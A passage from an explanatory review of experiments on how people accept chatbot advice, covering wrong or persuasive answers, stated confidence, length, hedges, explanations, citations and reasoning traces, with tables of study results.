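| 1b (recorded replies) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (reminders) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 (reminders) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
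| 4 (unsolicited advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (unsolicited advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. They may not have believed it, though, because when there is no penalty for a wrong answer, a person with no idea loses nothing by giving an answer such as "monkey". The confidence ratings in experiment 2 are better evidence of belief. When no money was at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

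The advice also reduced the number of right answers. In experiment 3, when no money was at stake, people working alone answered about 41% of the questions wrong, while people with AI answered about 88% wrong. Of those 47 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, about 30 replaced a "don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. Two of the 18 recorded replies contained an answer that the researchers accepted, so a person who copied every reply would have got about 11% right. When no money was at stake, the groups with AI got between 7% and 11% right.

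When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "don't know". With these incentives, they asked for advice slightly less often (about 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2) and got more answers right. But in experiment 3, the typical participant with AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it and nothing for anyone who answered "don't know" every time.

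Under that rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 2, people who had AI and money at stake reported average confidence of 73.5, so answering was sensible by their own estimate. They were overconfident, and the payment rule did little to correct that. People without AI instead answered too often, attempting 79% of the questions with average confidence of only 37.7.

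These figures describe how people respond when a chatbot's advice is nearly always wrong, not how often chatbots give such advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others.

### A chatbot that argues for the wrong answer

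A chatbot can also actively try to change someone's mind. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-option quiz questions, including trivia and forecasting questions. Some people worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. On about half the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

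When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when humans argued for it. But people working alone chose the wrong answer on about 30% of the questions. Claude's misleading arguments cut the share of correct answers from 70.2% to 55.1%, while its truthful arguments raised it to 82.4%. The average of 55.1% and 82.4% is slightly below 70.2%, so advice that was right half the time did not improve accuracy overall, although it had in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The quiz takers here knew more to begin with, so Claude had fewer mistakes to correct.

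In a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3 and a different mix of questions, people accepted misleading arguments 34.7% of the time, less often than they accepted Claude's. But DeepSeek's arguments lowered people's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, slightly more than Claude's did.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by similar amounts in the three sets of experiments. Without incentives, the drop was about 12 to 14 points in Shaw and Nave's first and third experiments, 17 to 20 in those by Marcoccia and colleagues, and 15 to 18 in the quizzes. As a share of the answers people would have got right alone, though, the drop was slightly more than a fifth in the quizzes, about 30% on the puzzles and about two thirds on the film questions. The less people knew about a subject, the larger the share of their right answers they gave up. The tasks differ in too many other ways to prove that knowledge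 was the reason, but that explanation fits the common experience that weakly held beliefs are easier to abandon.

People also became more resistant to misleading arguments during the quiz. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success in arguing for right answers barely changed. After people had resisted Claude at least once, with 80% confidence or more in the right answer, they accepted its later arguments 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Nobody had told them that Claude was wrong, so they could only have judged it by what they already knew.

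### When is it reasonable to defer?

Anyone who relies on a usually reliable source, such as a doctor, map or encyclopaedia, will sometimes accept a wrong answer, and people don't usually consider this foolish. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the AI is better than the person at the task. If so, a high rate of accepting wrong answers doesn't necessarily show poor judgement.

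The objection holds if two conditions are met. The source must be right more often than the person would be on questions of that kind, and checking must cost more than it saves. Let a be the chance that the chatbot is right, q the chance that the person would be right alone, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, s the chance that a check would reveal an error and k the cost of checking. Deferring without a check is then reasonable if

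a > q and k > (1 − a) × s × L

Suppose the chatbot is wrong one time in twenty, and the government's website would always reveal the mistake. If a wrong answer would lead the woman in Leeds to waste £20 on an unnecessary insurance policy, checking saves her £1 on average. If she is packing for a flight, the five minutes it takes may well be worth more than that. But if a wrong answer about her cover could leave her with a £2,000 hospital bill, checking is worth £100, and she should check.

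People should be judged by what they have reason to believe about a, q and the rest, not by what an experimenter has secretly arranged. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) base their definition of overreliance on a similar idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure how often a person goes with the AI when the two recommend different answers, and compare this with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how reliable each party tends to be. A person overrelies only if they side with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues treat failure to recognise which particular AI answers are wrong as a separate problem, because it calls for a different remedy.

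Shaw and Nave's first experiment provides little evidence against the objection. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so even someone who knew these rates would have been slightly more accurate by always following it. Checking a proposed answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes only seconds, but participants earned nothing extra for being right, so they had little reason to check.

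Their third experiment is a better test, because people had money at stake and saw the chatbot's errors. They could solve 64% of the puzzles alone, so following a chatbot that was right half the time was no longer a good policy. They became more selective, as the rational account predicts, but still followed 58% of the wrong answers and did no better than they would have without help. Guo and colleagues use as their baseline whichever does better alone, the person or the chatbot. People with the chatbot did slightly better than that baseline in the first experiment and slightly worse in the third.

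Participants could have been sensibly delegating to a tool they expected to be reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the advice was usually wrong. The participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. They got only 28% right by themselves, and a person familiar with good chatbots could reasonably expect one to do better than that. The experiments do show how harmful that expectation can be when it is false.

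People had more reason for caution in the quiz, since they knew the advice might be unhelpful and they could get 70% of the answers right without it. Most of them rejected wrong answers. But nobody told them how often their partner would mislead them, and an argument that seems sound can persuade people even if its source is doubtful.

Jones and colleagues ran the most direct test by varying the chatbot's record. In the experiment where 42% of students let a chatbot talk them out of a confident right answer, the chatbot had first argued for the right answer on four other questions or for the wrong one on all four. Students who learned the right answer after each earlier question gave in to the chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time, and to the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. For students who did not learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference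 that could easily be chance.

People therefore consider a chatbot's record when they can see it. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time lost none of its influence. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could use their own knowledge to learn something about the chatbot's accuracy, but Jones and colleagues made that harder by using questions on which students were confidently wrong as often as they were confidently right. In ordinary use, feedback on a chatbot's advice is often late or missing.

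Some of the students' behaviour is still hard to defend as reasonable. If a person's errors are unrelated to the adviser's and the arguments add nothing, someone who is 95% sure of their answer to a two-option question, as these students were on average, should switch only if the adviser is right more than 95% of the time. Students who knew that their confidence was often misplaced could reasonably defer to a less accurate adviser, since they had answered only about half of the original questions correctly. But that doesn't justify giving in to a chatbot that they had just seen fail four times out of four, as 21% did. Students also trusted the chatbot before they had evidence that it was accurate. In the first two experiments they relied on it heavily from the first conversation, and in the fourth they went along with a language model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time.

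Raees and Papangelis reject the defence of deference more broadly. They argue that appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong, so a person who follows a highly accurate system on everything may perform well but is merely complying with it. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the same person could be relying on the system exactly as much as they should. The disagreement is partly about the person's role. A traveller who just wants the right answer can reasonably accept everything a sufficiently accurate chatbot says. But an employee whose job is to catch the chatbot's errors contributes nothing by doing so, however rarely the chatbot is wrong.

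## Does confident, fluent or long text make errors more believable?

A reader who can't check a chatbot's claim has to judge it by how it is written and by what they have heard about the chatbot. Confident wording and longer explanations make people more willing to believe an answer, whether it is right or wrong. The evidence that easy-to-read text has the same effect is older and comes mostly from studies of single sentences. What people have heard about a chatbot clearly changes how they rate it, but its effect on whether they accept wrong answers is less certain.

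These features usually occur together. To find out which of them persuaded the woman in Leeds that she needed insurance, a researcher could put the same false rule in plainer words, add two paragraphs about the Schengen area, insert "definitely", or tell her that the chatbot is the newest on the market. Each change tests one feature only if the others stay the same, and a model that rewrites an answer to sound surer often changes its length and content too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids most of this problem by swapping single words, such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", whether or not the text contains an error. It also includes a check that the swaps don't affect length.

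### Ease of reading

Psychologists call how easy information feels to take in "processing fluency". In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible but obscure statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students became more inclined to believe the statements that came up every time, even false ones, probably because familiar sentences are easier to process. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this idea more directly in 1999 by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

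Christian Unkelbach showed in 2007 that people can learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. After training in which the easy statements were usually false, they judged easy statements less likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach later argued that relying on ease is reasonable as long as most of the statements people come across are true.

Fluency is a less useful sign of accuracy in chatbot answers because the wrong ones read as easily as the right ones. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI. They found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Participants who received feedback partly unlearned this. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) raises the possibility that smooth prose can also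 hide content lost in AI translation, since a reader who doesn't know the original language can judge little except the smoothness.

In an experiment with 81 people, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found no reliable difference between participants' ratings of fluent false text (6.28 on average) and true text (5.78). This doesn't prove that fluency misled them, because that would require evidence that the same falsehoods were less convincing in clumsy prose.

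Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to such a test. They had language models answer either in short, simple words or in long words and technical terms. Paid online raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So simple language didn't make answers seem truer, perhaps because technical terms suggest expertise, which offsets the effort of reading them.

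### How sure readers are, and how sure the model is

Steyvers and colleagues tested how much readers learn about a model's uncertainty from its written explanations. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". They then showed 301 participants from the United States the questions and the model's explanations, without the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each participant judged 40 answers.

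In the first experiment, 122 of them read explanations in the model's ordinary wording. The table compares their judgements with the model's probabilities. Its lower half shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure of discrimination is 50% for someone guessing and 100% for someone who always rates right answers higher.

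| | Model's probabilities | Readers, ordinary wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10 points | 26 points | 15 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15 points | 29 points | 23 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o (trivia) | 14 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
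| Discrimination, GPT-4o (trivia) | 78% | 59% | 69% |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration error between readers and model the calibration gap. It was small on trivia but large on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, because the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while readers of the ordinary explanations did only slightly better than guessing.

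In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. Each step up in stated confidence made readers more confident, whichever model wrote the text.

The last column of the table gives an estimate of what would happen if the wording followed the model's probability. Participants had seen each kind of wording at every level of model confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's probability was 65% or lower and "sure" ones when it was above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models.

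These estimates are somewhat too favourable, because the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 65% and calibration error was 20 points, which is still better than with ordinary wording. The explanations also differed in content as well as tone. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the model correctly answered that they end up with the same velocity, but the short "not sure" version raised a spurious doubt and then endorsed a different option. A reader who lost confidence after that was responding to that argument as well as the stated uncertainty.

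Being better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who don't know a better one and can't look one up.

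### Length

The second experiment also varied the length of the replies. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Readers were least confident in these bare replies and most confident in the long explanations. But their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare replies, and the data favoured length making no difference.

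A longer explanation may make an answer more believable because of its content rather than its length. An explanation usually gives reasons to accept the answer, and a longer one gives more of them. It also tends to contain more facts, figures and citations. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) treats these as a separate feature, called detail, and varies it independently of stated confidence.

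People who rate the quality of answers also favour length. The raters in research by Hosking and colleagues preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three members of the research team scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them, and two others analysed the scores. The evaluators complained that some clear and complete answers were too brief, but rarely objected to unnecessary material. They often treated a long list of references as a sign of credibility, even when the sources were irrelevant or didn't open. On the rights of bus passengers after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the extra length didn't bring a matching gain in quality.

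In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no UNESCO charter on AI education, then listed changes as though there had been one. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, although all were academics who knew the purpose of the study. This shows that people who are looking for errors can miss fairly obvious ones. The study can't show how much length contributed, because it had so few evaluators and no shorter versions of the same answers for comparison.

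### Assertive and invented answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested assertiveness. They told some models to answer in a cautious and uncertain way and others to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Online raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a smaller sample more carefully themselves.

| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
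|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the styles in the opposite order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The exact gaps are uncertain, because the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, and the raters may not have marked the real errors. The cautious answers also differed in content, since they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

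Raters' overall impression of an answer may explain part of the effect. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a reply that belonged to a different question, the raters marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although their instructions were to judge the facts separately. Raters probably also mark fewer factual errors in an answer that seems good overall, and they tended to give assertive answers higher ratings for quality (a correlation of 0.68).

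People may even prefer an answer they know is false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT replies about events too recent for the model to know about. One reply admitted that it might not know the answer and the other made one up, and the instructions explained this. People chose the invented reply in 69.6% of pairs. A second group of 80 people, who then had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen reply was true or false, chose the invented reply in 68.3% of pairs. Those who had chosen it judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time, so most of them had not been fooled.

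The result therefore shows which replies participants preferred, not which they believed. They had no use for the information and earned 50 cents whatever they chose, so some may have picked whichever reply looked more like an answer. In their comments, however, they wrote that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more. A developer who collects such choices as training data would see only which reply they chose, not these comments.

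### What readers have heard about the chatbot

People often know a chatbot's reputation before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 Americans one of six GPT or Claude models and a page introducing it. A third read an accurate description, a third read about a stronger model than the one they would use, and a third read about a weaker one. Before using the model, people who expected the stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected the weaker one rated it 4.79. The difference between these two groups shrank over three tasks but did not disappear.

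The change in a person's ratings was almost unrelated to the quality of the work they produced with the model (correlations of −0.01 and 0.11 on two rating scales). It was more strongly related to whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50). Quality did depend on which model people actually used, but the model's description made no reliable difference to it.

None of this directly measures belief in errors, because the tasks were to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The closest evidence is that people who expected a stronger model handed in acronyms about twice as similar to the model's own wording as those who expected a weaker one. Morabito and colleagues argue that in advice tasks, where a person decides whether to accept an answer, more trust would almost automatically change the result. This is plausible, since the students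 in the study by Jones and colleagues gave in to a chatbot far less often after seeing it fail four times in a row. But those students' expectations came from a visible record, and expectations set by an advertisement may have less influence.

### Do hedges help, or do they just spread doubt?

A hedge is a phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". If hedges make readers distrust every answer equally, readers will accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. That would change only their acceptance bias, which is their overall tendency to accept answers. Hedges should therefore be tested on whether they improve discrimination, which is readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

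Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could search the web. Some had no AI, while the others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half the answers included a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers added the hedges at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

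First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI had the highest share of correct answers, 74.2%, and nearly all of them searched the web.

In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same yes or no as the AI. The values of d' (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) were calculated from group averages, so they are approximate. A less negative c means people were less ready to accept the AI's answers.

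| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.9 | −0.5 |

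Within each group, a hedge made people less likely to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hedges were placed at random, so by themselves they could hardly have helped people spot the wrong answers. But on unhedged answers, the first-person group also did better than the group that saw no hedges, accepting 56% of the wrong ones instead of 67%. Seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" may have made people more cautious about all the answers. Hedges also led some people to better sources. In the first-person group, 34% reported using their own web search for answers with a hedge, compared with 23% for answers without one.

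The benefit of hedging depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the same effects held for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, then for every 100 answers with a first-person hedge, people would reject about three more right answers and accept about 0.4 fewer wrong ones. With impersonal hedges, they would reject about 11 more right answers and accept about 0.8 fewer wrong ones. A reliable chatbot should therefore hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

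Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried to help people tell right answers from wrong ones by showing them the model's own uncertainty, again on medical questions with half the AI's answers wrong. They divided 192 people into four equal groups, which saw either no uncertainty, a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words shaded in red. The three groups that saw uncertainty got between 61.7% and 64.8% of the questions right, slightly less than the 65.7% in the group that saw none, though the differences could be due to chance. Shading increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step reduced the share of answers on which people opened a source link from 55.7% to 31.8%, perhaps because people thought the scores made checking unnecessary. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy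 did not improve partly because the questions were hard and partly because models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

Even fairly accurate hedges can stop people from accepting about as many right answers as wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI hedged when a measure of its own uncertainty was high, and 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Hedging lowered acceptance of those wrong turns from 57% to 41%, but it also lowered acceptance of the right turns it flagged by mistake from 87% to 49%. For every 100 hedges, that would mean about 11 fewer wrong turns accepted and a similar drop in the number of right turns accepted. The sample was too small to rule out chance. When hedges marked only wrong turns, acceptance of right turns barely changed.

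Models' unprompted hedges are still a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and believed the rest would accept 89% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

Vague questions are a particular problem. When a question left out something the answer depended on, the models were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 answers named the missing information or stated an assumption. "Do I need travel insurance?" is vague because it gives neither the traveller's nationality nor the destination. The words "if you need a visa" would have told the woman in Leeds what to check, whereas "I'm not sure" might have made her doubt the reply.

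## Do explanations, reasoning traces and citations help people spot errors?

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many also add links or show some of the text that the model produced before answering. This extra material could expose errors. If a chatbot tells the woman in Leeds that she needs insurance because every visitor to Spain needs a visa, she can tell that the reason is false because she has been there without one. But the extra material could also make any answer more convincing. If the chatbot adds that the rules require €30,000 of medical cover, which is true for people who need a visa, the false claim looks better researched.

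If explanations expose errors, people who read them should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but if explanations only persuade, people should accept more of both. In most experiments people do accept more of both, but the increase is often larger for right answers, so neither hypothesis is entirely correct.

An explanation here means the reasons a chatbot gives for an answer, which may have little to do with how it reached that answer. But in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), nine of the 16 people interviewed just after using ChatGPT thought its explanations showed, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers.

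### Reasons for right and wrong answers

An earlier fact-checking experiment found that explanations had a large benefit and a large drawback. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes how 80 people judged claims that others had written to be hard to check, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another group also read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which included a verdict that was right for 78% of the claims. A third group read ten passages from Wikipedia instead of the explanation.

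People who read GPT-3.5's explanations judged 74% of the claims correctly, about the same as those who read passages (73%) and well above those who saw only the claims (59%). They also took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for those who read passages. But the explanations helped only when GPT-3.5 was right. In those cases, people who read them were correct 87% of the time, against 61% for people who saw only the claims. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, they were correct 35% of the time, against 49%.

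When the verdict was right, 39% of people without help disagreed with it, compared with 13% of those who read the explanation, so the explanation persuaded about two thirds of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. When the verdict was wrong, disagreement fell from 49% to 35%, which means the explanation persuaded fewer than a third. Readers were therefore not just copying the verdict, but wrong explanations still left them less accurate than people with no help.

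Si and colleagues had no group that saw the verdict without the reasons, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict. Kim and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, in random order, and never learned which answers were right. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both the right and the wrong answers.

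The last column of the table is an average for right and wrong answers, which were equally common.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute rates. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 70% to 79% and of wrong answers from 73% to 80%, averaged over answers with and without sources. These similar increases are close to what the persuasion hypothesis predicts.

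When there were no sources, participants also rated explained wrong answers almost the same as explained right ones for how well the response justified its answer (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Explanations also made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about roughly 65% of the wrong answers that had no explanation or sources, but only 28% of those with an explanation. In a real conversation, a follow-up question might have revealed the error.

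### Links that people rarely open

Sources had a better effect. On average, across answers with and without explanations, they raised acceptance of right answers from 73% to 77% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from about 81% to 73%. The links were real and relevant and led to mostly accurate pages, so people who opened them could often find the right answer. In comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources.

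But participants opened a link in only about 26% of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time and accepted the wrong one 63% of the time. Those who had not opened a link gave the right answer 24% of the time. Some of this difference probably comes from the kind of person who opens links.

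The choice between giving sources alone and adding an explanation is less clear. In this experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.7. If those effects stayed the same however often the chatbot was right, people would give more correct answers with both whenever it was right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would be correct in about 77% of cases with both and 71% with sources alone, but they would still accept more of the wrong answers with both.

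These results depend on the quality of the sources. In ordinary use, a link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim beside it, and people who don't open the link can't tell. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how such citations affect people's preferences. They added a section for web-searching chatbots to Chatbot Arena and, in seven weeks, collected 12,652 votes comparing two replies to users' own questions.

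Users tended to prefer replies with more citations, as well as longer replies. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. They then added the number of each kind to a statistical model of the votes. This model has the same form as the reward-model formula for paired choices, so each coefficient adds to a reply's score:

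| Citations in the reply | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |
| Contradicting the claim | No reliable effect | – |

The units are normalised, so one unit doesn't mean one citation. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Replies with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users liked. But users seem to treat citations as a good sign in themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources, and long reference lists impressed the evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues. An experimenter could test this directly by randomly giving copies of a wrong answer either supporting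 or irrelevant links for its claims.

### Do reasoning traces only persuade?

A reasoning trace gives the reader more to inspect than an ordinary explanation does. It may show several attempts at a problem, including mistakes and corrections. But it isn't a reliable record of the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show users something closer to a summary than the full trace.

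Palod and colleagues compared these formats using the entrance-exam problems that their participants could rarely solve. They randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. All five groups saw the problem and an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw the model's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards.

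The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. It says only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The published results don't support either claim well.

The paper reports each group's accuracy and H, the share of right answers the group accepted. Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted is H + 1 − 2 × accuracy. For the group shown traces, this gives 0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The first four columns of figures below come from the published H and this calculation, and the false trust rates come directly from the paper.

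| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d') | Acceptance bias (c) | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 47% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 44% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 41% |

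Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates, in which traces made no difference to acceptance of wrong answers.) People therefore told right answers from wrong ones better with traces than with the answer alone, and about as well as with two-sided explanations. The one-sided argument fits the paper's description better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

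Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the answer-only group had the highest false trust rate of the five groups. In a footnote, they attribute that rate to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. If so, the other groups did better because the extra text gave them some useful information.

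Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The difference between 0.58 and 0.19 has a rough 95% margin of error of 0.5 either way, so even that difference could be due to chance. The experiment gives little reason to think that traces only persuade people, but it doesn't establish that traces help people spot errors.

Reasoning traces may be most useful to readers who know least about the problem. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, those who saw a trace judged 59% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. When people said they could solve it immediately, those who saw a trace did worse, at 64% compared with 80%. Few problems fell into this second group, so the reversal is uncertain.

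### Arguments for and against

Showing people arguments both for and against a claim should help them spot errors if the case for a wrong answer is usually weaker than the case against it. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, then showed participants both arguments without a verdict. When the ordinary one-sided explanation was wrong, participants who saw both arguments were correct 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw the one-sided explanation. When the one-sided explanation was right, however, seeing both arguments lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%.

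One reason for the loss is that the model could invent evidence for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The model correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he ranked third when arguing for it. Someone who didn't know the record and couldn't look it up had no way to choose between the two arguments. In 27% of cases, people instead relied on the fact that both arguments supported the same conclusion, even though the model had been told to argue for opposite ones.

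Discrimination can also be estimated from these averages if agreeing with GPT-3.5's original verdict counts as accepting it. It is about 0.74 with one-sided explanations and 0.76 with two-sided ones, so the second argument made people more sceptical but hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong. Similarly, in Palod and colleagues' results, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted both wrong and right answers about 8 percentage points less often than people who saw traces.

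As with hedges, this extra caution does more harm when the AI is usually right. At GPT-3.5's accuracy of 78%, the figures from Si and colleagues imply that people would be correct about 69% of the time with two-sided explanations, compared with the 74% they achieved with one-sided ones.

### Which flaws do people notice?

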